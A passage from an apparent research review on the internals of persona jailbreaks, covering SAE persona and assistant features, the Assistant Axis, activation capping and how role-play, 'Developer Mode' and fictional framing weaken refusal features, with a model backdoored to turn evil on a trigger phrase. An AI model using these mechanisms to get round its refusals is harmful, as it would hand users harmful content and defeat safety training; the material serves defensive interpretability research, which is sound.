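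The match in Qwen is looser. None of Arditi and Chen's ten Qwen feature descriptions mentions a role-play jailbreak, and the nearest features concern fictional villains and mischievous characters. Another feature is active on requests to glorify harmful people or atrocities, in contexts where the assistant refuses. Arditi and Chen picked the ten features by hand, so they could have left out a closer match.

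A feature's strongest examples can show that jailbreaks are among the texts that activate it most, but not what share of jailbreaks activate it or how often it is active on harmless prompts. Arditi and Chen did not run an equivalent of OpenAI's test on 30,000 prompts, so none of the features in the table has an AUROC.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) have since used the same Llama SAE to study individual jailbreaks in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Persona features had no visible role in the one case they describe at length. They start with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. They then rerun the jailbreak version, copying in activations from the refused version. Each step changes one feature direction at one token, and they choose the change with the largest estimated effect. They treat the jailbreak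 as undone when the first token of the reply matches the refusal. In Llama, this took about six changes on average.

In Kumar and Ahuja's example, a prompt telling Llama it was operating in a privileged "Developer Mode" led it to answer a question about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11, where all the Llama features in the table come from, were enough to restore the refusal. One change strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a token that introduces the assistant's reply, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding requests at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt made the request look like an innocent programming task.

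Kumar and Ahuja's method searches for the smallest sufficient repair, so a persona feature could have been active, or even helped the jailbreak, without appearing in the result. Their interpretation of the features is also uncertain in places. When they repeated the analysis at layer 3, the last of five changes strengthened a feature for harmless questions, yet the model refused. They think they probably misread that feature. Still, this jailbreak is a reason not to assume that every "unrestricted assistant" prompt works by making the model adopt a villainous persona, since such a prompt may succeed mainly by making a request look harmless.

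### Reading the instruction and writing the answer

The 30,000 prompts in OpenAI's test came without replies, so #10 must have become active while the model was reading them. Wang and colleagues found that in real chats it is also active on jailbroken replies and on offensive passages from the user, and these cases need different explanations.

Persona features could be active on the instruction simply because the model is comprehending it. A model has to represent a villain to process a text about one, even if the text is a request it is about to refuse. A high peak on the prompt therefore doesn't show that the model has taken on the character. The offensive passages are an even clearer example, since a user may paste in abusive text only to ask whether it breaks a forum's rules, and the assistant may answer properly.

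Activity during the reply is closer to the behaviour we care about, but it is hard to interpret because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A feature may be active halfway through a cruel answer partly because the answer is already cruel. It could also help keep the answer cruel, and a correlation can't separate these two explanations.

The most informative place to measure feature activity is at the last tokens before the reply begins. Activity there can't be a reaction to the reply's wording, though it may still be left over from the instruction. Arditi and Chen's search used this position, but with medical questions rather than jailbreaks. Of the features in the table, their discriminatory-speech feature comes closest to predicting harmful text before it is written.

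A persona instruction can also keep affecting the model after the reply has started. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) pushed a model towards refusal while it processed the prompt. Under a role-play jailbreak, the model began with a refusal but then drifted back into character and towards the harmful answer. The paper attributes this to the model rebuilding the persona as it writes from the instruction, which is still in the context. The push only halved the success rate of role-play jailbreaks, but it reduced the rate to 5.0% for jailbreaks that dictate how the reply should start and to 16.5% for fictional framing, neither of which sets up a persona.

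These researchers studied a direction rather than an SAE feature. The direction that role-play text adds to a harmful prompt's activations had a cosine of −0.30 with the refusal direction. The two are somewhat opposed, but less than a tenth of either one's squared length lies along the other, so adding a persona does more to the activations than reduce refusal.

### Persona vectors and the "evil" direction

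Directions of this kind have a longer history in work on character. A persona vector is a direction that stands for a chosen trait, such as evil or flattery, which researchers compute by comparing replies that show the trait with replies that don't:

v = (average a in replies with the trait) − (average a in replies without it)

The averages run over the tokens of the replies. Lu and colleagues built their role vectors in a similar way, averaging over every token of the answers in which the model had sufficiently taken on the role. To see how strongly a new reply expresses the trait, researchers average its activations and measure how far the result extends along v:

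p = (ā · v) / |v|

A researcher names the trait before computing a persona vector, whereas an SAE feature is found first and named afterwards. This avoids a search through millions of candidates, but the vector includes everything that differs between the two sets of replies. If the evil replies are also more compliant, more emotional and more violent in subject, v is a blend of all of these. A persona vector for evil may overlap with #10, but the two are different measurements.

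*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* makes the clearest claim that jailbreaks activate such a direction. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on health questions with answers that GPT-5 had written in an evil character. They then tried what they call persona-aligned jailbreaks, which suit the trained-in character without naming it or telling the model to drop its safety rules. One prompt for the evil character flatters the model as superior and free of moral constraints. Successful jailbreaks scored high on the evil direction, while direct requests that the model refused did not.

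The same pattern appeared in a second model, which was trained to be evil only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its training data consisted of 500 evil answers to prompts with the trigger and 500 good answers to prompts without it. The evil direction became active only when the trigger was present and the jailbreak succeeded.

Both results come from models that were fine-tuned to have an evil character. The same prompts had little effect on the unmodified versions. On 100 malicious instructions, the jailbreaks for the evil character succeeded 0% of the time with the original Qwen and 81% of the time with the fine-tuned one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rates were 1% and 76%. A reply counted as a success only if it contained usable harmful content, which is a stricter test than failing to refuse. The results therefore show how a prompt can bring out a character instilled by fine-tuning,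 but jailbreaks that succeed on ordinary chat models may work differently.

The comparison also doesn't separate persona from compliance, and the measurement makes this worse. The researchers averaged over the reply, and they had also built the vector from replies. A vector that separates evil replies from others will have a high value on an evil reply and a low value on a polite refusal, whatever caused the model to write either one. The researchers describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

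Their own figures give some reason to doubt that a model must take on an evil character to be jailbroken. They trained other versions of the models to be sycophantic or to make things up confidently, and attacked each with prompts suited to its character. The fabricating version of Qwen gave usable harmful content 81% of the time, as often as the evil version, and the sycophantic version did so 45% of the time. The researchers report values along the evil direction only for the evil models, so we don't know whether it was active in the others.

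Separating persona from compliance would require two more groups: persona prompts that failed and plain requests that succeeded. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o could supply the second group, because it answers most harmful requests without any persona. If feature #10 stayed inactive while that model complied, the feature would have more to do with persona than with compliance.

### The same persona prompt, with and without success

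Comparing successes and failures under one persona prompt removes part of this problem. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) did this in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* with four fixed role-play prompts, which placed a request in an academic threat analysis, a military intelligence task, a security exercise or a historical case study. They used 920 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, on the same topic and in the same form. Across four open models, refusal rates for the harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the role-play text and from 0% to 10.4% with it.

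For each prompt, the researchers took the requests that a model refused when asked directly, and divided them by whether the role-play version still met with a refusal. They then measured how different the model's activations were for harmful and harmless requests, at the request itself and at the tokens just before the reply:

ρ = (δ · r) / |r|²

The vector r is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without the role-play, and δ is the same difference with it. A score of 1 means the difference along r is as strong with the role-play as without it, and 0 means it has vanished.

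| | Refusal lost | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

These ranges cover three of the models, on one benchmark and in the later layers. The fourth model lacked one of the two groups. When refusal was lost, the score at the request itself was still 0.75 to 0.80. So the models still represented the request as harmful, but that signal was much weaker where the answer starts. It was weak there even when the model refused. The contrast between the two columns is modest and rests on relatively few refusals, because the models rarely refused under the role-play.

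Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure persona features, but their design shows what such features could explain. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a fixed persona description comes before the request, its activations are the same whether the jailbreak succeeds or fails. A high peak for #10 on the description could make success more likely in general, but it can't explain why one request succeeds and another fails, because that difference has to arise at the request or later.

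The researchers also tested how much each part of the role-play prompts contributed to harmful compliance, and the persona added less than the other parts. They divided each prompt into three parts: the persona and its assignment, the scenario, and a closing section of tasks and output rules. They then tested all eight combinations. With no persona, adding the scenario to the closing section raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing section to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

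The persona could add less in that last comparison because the scenario and rules already worked without it. These personas were also professionals with a plausible reason to ask, unlike the transgressive characters that activate #10. A villain persona might add more. But many role-play jailbreaks use respectable characters, and a monitor that relied on #10 alone could easily miss them.

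## What happens to the features of the default assistant

Post-training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant. A persona jailbreak might replace this character with a new one, in which case the assistant's features should become inactive while the new character speaks. Alternatively, the model might add the new character to the assistant, whose features would then stay active during the role-play. The difference matters for defences because chat models learn to refuse and to give careful advice as the assistant. A defence can strengthen the assistant's features if they are still active, but has to reactivate them if they are not.

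### Features that weaken after training on bad advice

The search that found the toxic persona feature (#10) covered only features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. In December 2025, OpenAI examined the 1,000 features at the other end of the ranking, whose activity fell most. Their ranks are negative, starting with #-1.

This time the main test used the misaligned models. The researchers added each weakened feature back at every token, at 0.4 times the size of a typical activation, and several features made the answers less malicious. Of the ten strongest, two mark the answer in question-and-answer text, and five concern explanations or advice, such as planning advice and supportive tips from peers. The other three are active on sad news, quotations in official announcements, and legal or financial documents. Their link to an assistant is less obvious, but all three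 involve sober writing that a sarcastic or cruel speaker would rarely use.

Feature #-1 worked best. Adding it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, and incoherence also stayed below 1%. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. Since the answers stayed coherent under such strong steering, the models probably use a similar direction whenever they answer normally.

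OpenAI called #-1 the assistant persona feature partly because it peaks on the token that opens each assistant message, before the reply has any content. No other feature in the SAE is as active there. Feature #-1 is also slightly active on the name "ChatGPT" in the system message, on "you" in the user's message, and on many tokens of the reply. When the model answered the same questions both as the assistant and as a user, #-1 ranked ninth among the features more active in the assistant's answers.

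GPT-5 also compared answers with #-1 steered up and down. It described those with #-1 steered up as clear, neutral and practical, and those with it steered down as creative, abstract and whimsical, without mentioning malice in either description.

The steering results on the original GPT-4o fit this. Many of the weakened features help a misaligned model recover when added, but do little to make a normal model misaligned when subtracted. Steering with #10, by contrast, can make a model either more or less malicious. OpenAI describes features like #10 as active drivers of misalignment and the weakened ones as protective.

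One explanation for the asymmetry is that weakening the assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. Most characters a model can write are not malicious, so a model that loses some of its assistant manner will usually become whimsical or literary. Fine-tuning on bad advice also strengthens the toxic and sarcastic features, which would push the model towards a worse character. Reversing either change could then help, as it did in these experiments.

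The recovery shows that #-1 can suppress malicious answers, but not that losing #-1 caused them. Adding 0.4 of a typical activation at every token may raise #-1 well above its old level, and that much "consumer advice" might override any other manner of speaking, whatever made the model malicious. A more precise test would hold #-1 at its strength before fine-tuning and change nothing else. Measuring #10 during the recovery would also help. If #10 stayed high while the answers became harmless, the two features would not be opposite settings of a single switch.

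OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one. Even if that is right, it may not apply to jailbreaks, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues could partly check this by ending each of the 30,000 prompts on which they tested feature #10 with the marker that opens a reply, and measuring feature #-1 there.

### The Assistant Axis

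Lu and colleagues approached the same question without an SAE. They started with the role vectors from their 275-role experiment, using only answers in which the model had fully taken on the character. They also put the same questions to the model with a neutral instruction or none at all, which gave them an average for the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

v = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

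The direction v was computed separately at every layer. An activation with a high value along v resembles the assistant's usual state, and one with a low value resembles role-play.

Any two groups of answers will probably differ somewhat, so the researchers checked whether this difference is important within the model. They applied principal component analysis to the role vectors to find the directions along which they vary most. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and trickster. The default assistant was close to one end of that direction but nearer the middle of the others. The cosine between the main direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Resemblance to the assistant therefore seems to be the main way these characters differ, even though the calculation didn't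 use the default answers.

Like a persona vector, the axis is a difference between two labelled groups of answers, not an SAE feature. It therefore combines everything that distinguishes the assistant from the average role, which may include tone, vocabulary, statements about being an AI, and willingness to refuse. Every activation also has some value along the axis, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most tokens.

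The other end of the axis is an average of hundreds of characters, so it doesn't represent a villain. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma strongly in that direction, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen often invented a human life for itself, with a birthplace and years of professional experience.

Feature #-1 and the axis come from different models, but each seems to draw on material its model learned before it became an assistant. Feature #-1 comes from an SAE trained on a base model, where it responds to explanatory web pages. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose.

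Steering the models along the axis towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks, and the models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Steering them away from the assistant increased harmful answers only slightly, possibly because the jailbreaks already worked most of the time, which left little room for an increase.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with a jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot, using 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to 57.7%. They used a lower strength for steering away (0.50 against 0.75 on their scale), so the two changes are not directly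 comparable. Still, steering away didn't help the jailbreak much, even though it failed almost half the time without steering and so had room to improve.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harmful answers. They gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second, combining 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions. The model's position along the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the result depended on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. This is what we would expect if leaving the assistant permits harmful behaviour and the new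 character determines whether it happens.

### Capping activations along the axis

Constant steering towards the assistant would also change harmless conversations. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation's value along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

a′ = a − v · min( a · v − τ, 0 )

Here v has a length of 1. If τ is 10 and an activation has a value of 4 along the axis, the minimum in the formula is −6, so the formula adds 6v and raises the value to 10. An activation with a value of 12 doesn't change, because capping, despite its name, only sets a lower limit on the model's resemblance to the assistant.

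The researchers set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the values from the answers they had used to map the roles. They applied it at every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80, all in the second half of the network. They report capping results for those two models but not for Gemma.

On 1,100 persona jailbreaks, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, according to the paper. Anthropic gives roughly 50% in its summary, but the paper's figure is better to use because the paper describes the calculation. The reduction is relative to each model's original rate, which ranged from 65.3% to 88.5%. After a 60% reduction, the jailbreaks would still succeed about 26% to 35% of the time, far more often than similar questions do without a persona.

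The paper reports that capping at the best settings caused no loss of capability on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved a few scores. However, the researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on the persona jailbreaks and these benchmarks, so capping may do somewhat worse on new tests. None of the benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where forcing the model to resemble the assistant seems most likely to do damage.

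Capping may also need a separate calibration for each language. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two independent English runs. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state was below the floor that Lu and colleagues had set in English. Capping with the English settings would therefore alter ordinary answers in all of these languages, especially those with the least text on the web. The researchers used machine translation without human checks, which could account for some of the differences. Even so, this model seems unlikely to represent the assistant with exactly the same direction in every language.

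A low value on the axis doesn't show whether a persona has replaced the assistant. The axis is the assistant's average minus the average role, so the value falls if the assistant's part of the activation weakens or if the role's part grows. The model's behaviour under capping is more informative. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its value along the axis dropped, and it gave unethical help. Later questions asking for explanations gradually brought the value back to the assistant's normal range, and the model then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. With capping from the start, Qwen still agreed to play the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. At least in this conversation, the model could keep the role while behaving with the assistant's caution.

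### Role-played characters and story characters

An SAE can give a more direct answer, because researchers can use it to check whether particular assistant features remain active during a role-play. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Are My Names* with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open chat model from Google. They compared the model's features when it answered as the default assistant, when it played a character assigned by the system message, and when it wrote a story with characters in it.

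The role-played characters were a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. To bring out differences between the speakers, the researchers wrote 100 everyday messages and rewrote each one to express each of 25 emotions toward the model, the user themselves or a third party. That gave 7,500 samples for the assistant and 30,000 for the four characters. Another 5,000 samples asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion. The model wrote 50 tokens for each of the 42,500 samples.

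The researchers looked for features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and on the words "you" and "I". They applied three filters:

- A feature had to be active in at least 40% of samples at a boundary token, or 60% for the pronouns.
- They discarded features that were about equally common in every setting and character.
- Boundary features had to remain active when the instructions had different wording, such as "Respond as" instead of "You are".

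They then steered with each remaining feature in both directions on 12 test prompts. A language model judged the effects, and human judgments of 191 outputs matched its judgments 92% of the time. After the filters and the steering test, 108 features remained at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22, out of tens of thousands that had been active.

Fifteen of these features made other speakers behave more like the assistant. Six produced typical assistant behaviour, such as comforting the user or offering further help, without changing who the character was. Five concerned the model's nature, including being an AI. The other four made the model step out of the role or story and comment on it as the assistant. Steering with 50 random directions per layer, as a control, produced none of these effects.

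On average, the trait features were active in 81.8% of the assistant's samples and 56.6% of the role-play samples. In stories, each was active in at most 2.2% of samples. One feature, which leads the model to validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each of the four characters. A feature for being an artificial mind was active in at least 47% of samples for every character, including the three who are not machines.

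Danilov and colleagues conclude that when the model plays a character, it keeps a core of assistant features and adds features for the character's manner and interests. But the core weakens during role-play. On their measure of relative activity, the features that induce assistant behaviour scored 30% for the assistant and 18% for role-play at layer 17, and 47% and 15% at layer 22. Story characters scored zero at both layers. The characters also became more distinct in later layers. The assistant and all four characters shared 24 of the selected features at layer 9 but only nine at layer 22.

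The design probably exaggerates the contrast between role-play and stories. Many of the assistant and role-play prompts had identical user messages and differed only in the system message. An upset user was talking to the model in both settings, so a feature for comforting the user could be expected to be active. In the story setting, nobody was asking for comfort. A better comparison would have the user tell a story character about the same problem within the fiction.

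The steering results are less vulnerable to this objection. Five of the six trait features changed the behaviour of role-played characters but had no effect on story characters. The researchers also repeated the main analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a different set of SAEs. Features for the assistant's traits and nature were active in 74.2% of the assistant's samples on average and 56.4% of the role-play samples, compared with 0.1% or less of the stories. This shows that the pattern isn't specific to Gemma, but the repeat analysis used the same samples and pipeline, so the difference in the users' messages could affect the results for both models.

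### Immersive simulation

Danilov and colleagues found two features at layer 9 of Gemma, 4360 and 133, that seem to mark a role-play state in which the model writes as the character. They call this state Immersive Simulation Mode. Steering the features down makes the output read like an assistant trying to portray a character, often with an introduction in the assistant's voice. Steering them up makes the writing more literary and gives the character more depth and mannerisms.

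Feature 4360 is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens and seems to help start the performance. Feature 133 stays active through much of the character's speech. The table compares feature 133 with the trait features:

| Setting | Trait features, average share of samples | Feature 133, share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 81.8% | 4.3% |
| Role-played characters | 56.6% | 45% to 100% |
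| Characters in a requested story | 2.2% or less | 100% |

In role-play, the English teacher has the lowest figure for feature 133 and the style closest to the assistant's. The model may need little immersion to play someone who talks much as it normally does.

The immersive state can also appear without role-play. When users directed strong emotions at the model or themselves, the assistant sometimes used stage directions or a theatrical tone. Feature 133 was active in up to 23% of samples for stress and 16.2% for anger. Lu and colleagues saw a similar drift in therapy-like conversations, where their models moved away from the assistant end of the axis without a jailbreak. Danilov and colleagues suspect this is the same process. They built their own version of the axis for Gemma, and strengthening either feature moved the activations towards the role-play end.

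In Llama, one feature at layer 15 played a similar part. It was never active in the assistant's single answers but was active in nearly all role-play and story samples. In ten-turn conversations started from 12 emotional prompts, Gemma's feature 133 was highly active from the first turn, whereas Llama's feature started at zero and reached its average role-play level by the fourth. In three of the conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical. Immersion therefore doesn't always stop a model from refusing, although three conversations with one small model are weak evidence.

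### Whether a jailbroken persona keeps the assistant's features

The four characters in *Many Are My Names* were harmless, so the finding that they keep a core of assistant features can't be extended to persona jailbreaks without separate evidence. A teacher or a friendly dog can comfort an upset user without stepping out of character, which means the model can play them without suppressing the assistant's habits. But many of those habits conflict with the role of a violent extremist or an assistant without limits.

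The evidence so far is indirect, and most of it suggests that malicious characters weaken the assistant more. Fine-tuning on bad advice reduces #-1 and other advice features in GPT-4o. Persona jailbreaks also work much less well when capping keeps the model close to the assistant. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) adds evidence from a defence that steers SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B. The top 25 features it selected all weakened when a jailbreak was added to a harmful request, and only six were active on any jailbroken training sample. The paper infers that jailbreaks often suppress features the original request activates, rather than introduce new ones. Those features may represent the harmful request or the model's refusal more than the assistant's character, and the paper warns that individual SAE features are hard to interpret.

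Most likely, the model adds a harmless character to the assistant, while a malicious character suppresses some of the assistant's features and leaves others active. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same requests under harmless and malicious personas and, just before each reply, measuring the features that Danilov and colleagues identified. They would also need to compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones.

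Respectable personas, such as the professionals in Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts, would also be worth including. The model can play such a character while keeping the assistant's manner, so these jailbreaks might succeed with the trait features still fully active. If so, keeping the model in its assistant character would do little to stop them.

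## What happens to refusal features under a jailbreak

A persona jailbreak works only if the model doesn't refuse, so we need to know how persona features relate to refusal. A persona feature might turn off refusal by weakening the features that produce it. It might leave those features active but stop them from affecting the answer. Or it might make a harmful answer more likely while other parts of the prompt weaken refusal. Each possibility would look different inside the model during a jailbreak, and researchers have tested for some of these differences.

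### The refusal direction

Most of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which Arditi and other colleagues published in 2024, before Arditi and Chen searched for persona features. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the method. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

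r = (average a on harmful requests) − (average a on harmless requests)

The refusal direction, r, is calculated in the same way as a persona vector, but from requests instead of replies. Adding r to a model's activations makes refusal more likely, and removing their component along r makes it less likely. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that removing r from Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open model, raised the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 41.5%. Removing a random direction as a control gave a rate of 9.0%. Even without r, the model gave no harmful answer to more than half of the requests.

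When a model reads a harmful request, it may recognize that the request is harmful and also prepare to refuse. Both differ between the two sets of requests, so the formula for r mixes them. A jailbreak could remove only the preparation to refuse and leave the recognition intact.

An SAE can split the refusal direction into features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small model whose refusal direction consists largely of features for speaking style, such as hedging, deferential official language, polite phrasing, the first person and apology. Only one of the features produces the standard opening of a refusal, and that opening carries the causal effect. The paper compares refusals with wrong answers, not harmful ones, so other features may matter in a jailbreak. Still, the style features seem to describe how a chat assistant talks. If refusal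 in larger models depends on similar features, a persona could weaken it just by making the model talk differently.

### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo and colleagues used SAEs to separate recognition from refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They started with the features whose directions were closest to r, then used attribution to estimate how much each one affected whether the model refused or answered. They did this for seven categories of harmful requests that the models usually refused.

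Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were on the list for every category, while the rest were specific to some categories. Suppressing the shared features led to many more harmful answers than suppressing the specific ones, even within the category the specific ones came from. In Llama, suppressing only the specific features had little effect. Yeo and colleagues therefore call the shared features refusal features and the specific ones harm features. They based these names on how the features behave rather than on automatic labels, which can be unreliable.

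*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also uses SAEs to distinguish features shared across categories of refusal from features specific to one. It ranks features by how much more often they are active on harmful requests the model refuses than on harmless requests it answers. It excludes jailbroken requests so that the ranking reflects ordinary refusal.

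Harm features seem to activate refusal features. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features, the refusal features weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, measured at the last tokens before the reply, where refusal features are strongest. Suppressing a hundred times as many random features weakened them by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also reduced the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals usually do, much more than suppressing the random features did.

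Yeo and colleagues then examined jailbreaks that reword a harmful request to make it look harmless. These succeeded about 70% of the time on both models. GPT-4o rewrote each jailbreak as an openly harmful request, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version. The table shows how much weaker the features were on the jailbreak than on the open request:

| | Refusal features | Harm features |
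|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% weaker | 49% weaker |
| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% weaker | 30% weaker |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% weaker | 10% weaker |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% weaker | 5% weaker |

In both models, the refusal features lost about four times as much activity when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. This is evidence against a pure bypass, which would leave them active. The harm features differ more between the models. In the successful jailbreaks, Gemma seems to have partly stopped representing the harm, whereas Llama mostly continued to represent it. However, all the features came from a list chosen for closeness to r, so these harm features are linked to refusal, and others may behave differently.

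A test with classifiers also suggests that Llama's activations still represented the harm. Yeo and colleagues trained classifiers to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then gave them jailbreaks that had succeeded. They counted a classifier as correct if it grouped a jailbreak with the harmless requests, because the model had answered it. For Llama, a classifier that used the full activation did this only 3% of the time, so it grouped nearly every jailbreak with the harmful requests even though Llama had answered. A classifier that used only the refusal features scored 66%. Gemma's full activation was less consistent, at 52%, while its refusal features reached 85%.

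Zhao and colleagues made a similar distinction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) report that Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. They also cite a 2024 study by Ball and colleagues in which successful jailbreaks weakened the model's harmfulness signal. These findings are compatible if jailbreaks work in more than one way. The role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues studied seem closer to Zhao's description, because the difference between harmful and harmless requests was still strong at the request but had mostly faded by the start of the reply.

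Presenting a harmful request as fiction can weaken refusal features even when the request itself is unchanged. Yeo and colleagues appended short phrases that framed a harmful request as fictional or satirical, and the full phrases reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the drop came at the word that marked the request as fiction. Suppressing the harm features as well then had much less effect, apparently because that word had already produced most of the same effect. Such framing often accompanies a persona, but the researchers did not test persona jailbreaks separately, so we don't know how much a persona adds.

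### Silenced and dormant features

Yeo and colleagues identified refusal features on requests that the models refused, so they knew which features to check on jailbroken prompts. On a jailbroken prompt alone, a suppressed refusal feature looks like any other inactive feature, and about 99% of features are inactive on a given prompt. Swain and Dutta argue that methods examining only active features therefore miss part of how jailbreaks work.

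Swain and Dutta distinguish two reasons for a feature to be inactive. The prompt may contain nothing that would activate it, or it may contain something that would, but other features prevent it. They call the feature in the second case suppressed, and the other features its suppressors. In an invented example, a feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 3. A harmful request contributes 8, but features related to storytelling contribute −6, which leaves 2. The feature is therefore inactive, as it would be for a request about gardening.

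Their features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce what one part of a layer computes from its input. To find suppressed features that matter for refusal, they multiply three quantities:

score = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive is how strongly the activation points along the direction that turns the feature on. Suppression is the total negative influence of the other active features. Criticality is the share of refusals that become harmful answers when Swain and Dutta set the feature to zero. They standardize drive and suppression before multiplying to get the score. Drive and suppression are harder to separate than the score suggests, because drive is measured in the residual stream, which already includes the suppressors' contribution. Drive is therefore not the level the feature would reach without suppression.

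Swain and Dutta tested five small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of them base models without chat training. In each model, they selected 50 candidate features by comparing activity on refused and harmless prompts, then set each one to zero. For between 78% and 100% of the candidates, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. One refusal is a low threshold, but some features had a much larger effect. Zeroing a single feature in Gemma-3-4B-IT changed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

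The researchers compared refused requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests in three chat models. To create the jailbreaks, a second language model rewrote the requests as fiction, technical documentation or educational material until the target model answered. Of the 30 features they report for these models, 20 became weaker under the jailbreak, and suppression increased for 19 of those. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, where one feature's activity fell by 80% as its suppression quadrupled.

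A jailbreak can succeed without suppressing the feature most critical to refusal. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the feature that could change 82.5% of refusals became 16% more active under the attack. The jailbreaks presumably succeeded by weakening other features or by making this one less important to the answer. A feature's role in ordinary refusals therefore does not reliably predict its role in a particular jailbreak.

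Swain and Dutta also strengthened the suppressors without changing the prompt. At eight times their normal strength, the suppressors lowered the target feature by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals became harmful answers. Strengthening random active features in the same layers by the same factor lowered the target feature by 6% and changed 5% of refusals. The researchers conclude that suppressing a safety feature is enough to produce compliance. I think the experiment doesn't quite show this, because the suppressors also influence other features. If some suppressors represent storytelling, for example, strengthening them might make the model more willing to answer even if the safety feature stayed the same.

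Swain and Dutta also tried to reverse jailbreaks. Weakening the suppressors on a jailbroken prompt rarely brought refusal back, and neither did restoring the safety feature to its earlier strength. They infer that refusal depends on several features together.

Some of those features may act only as replacements. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), by Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, describes experiments that ablate (set to zero) groups of SAE features to find which ones refusal depends on. According to Swain and Dutta, repeated ablation revealed "hydra" features, which are dormant during an ordinary refusal but take over when other features are removed. An ablation test can therefore underestimate a feature's normal role, because a replacement may compensate for its loss.

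If a persona feature switched refusal off, we would expect to see suppression, since the persona feature could be one of the suppressors. Swain and Dutta's work doesn't establish that any suppressor is a persona feature, because they used one type of attack, which relied on reframing in general rather than on personas specifically, and did not test whether the suppressors represented characters.

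### Suppressing the persona and amplifying refusal

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* comes closer to a direct test. The researchers used a role-play jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a chat model that carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier tokens as GPT-4o or Llama does. They compared harmful prompts with and without the role-play text to get a persona direction:

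p = (average a with the role-play) − (average a without it)

They then suppressed this direction, amplified the refusal direction, or did both. The table also includes Mistral-7B, a more conventional model, which they attacked with a different persona, an amoral schemer. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, as judged by another language model:

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mistral-7B |
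|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Suppress the persona only | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Amplify refusal only | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

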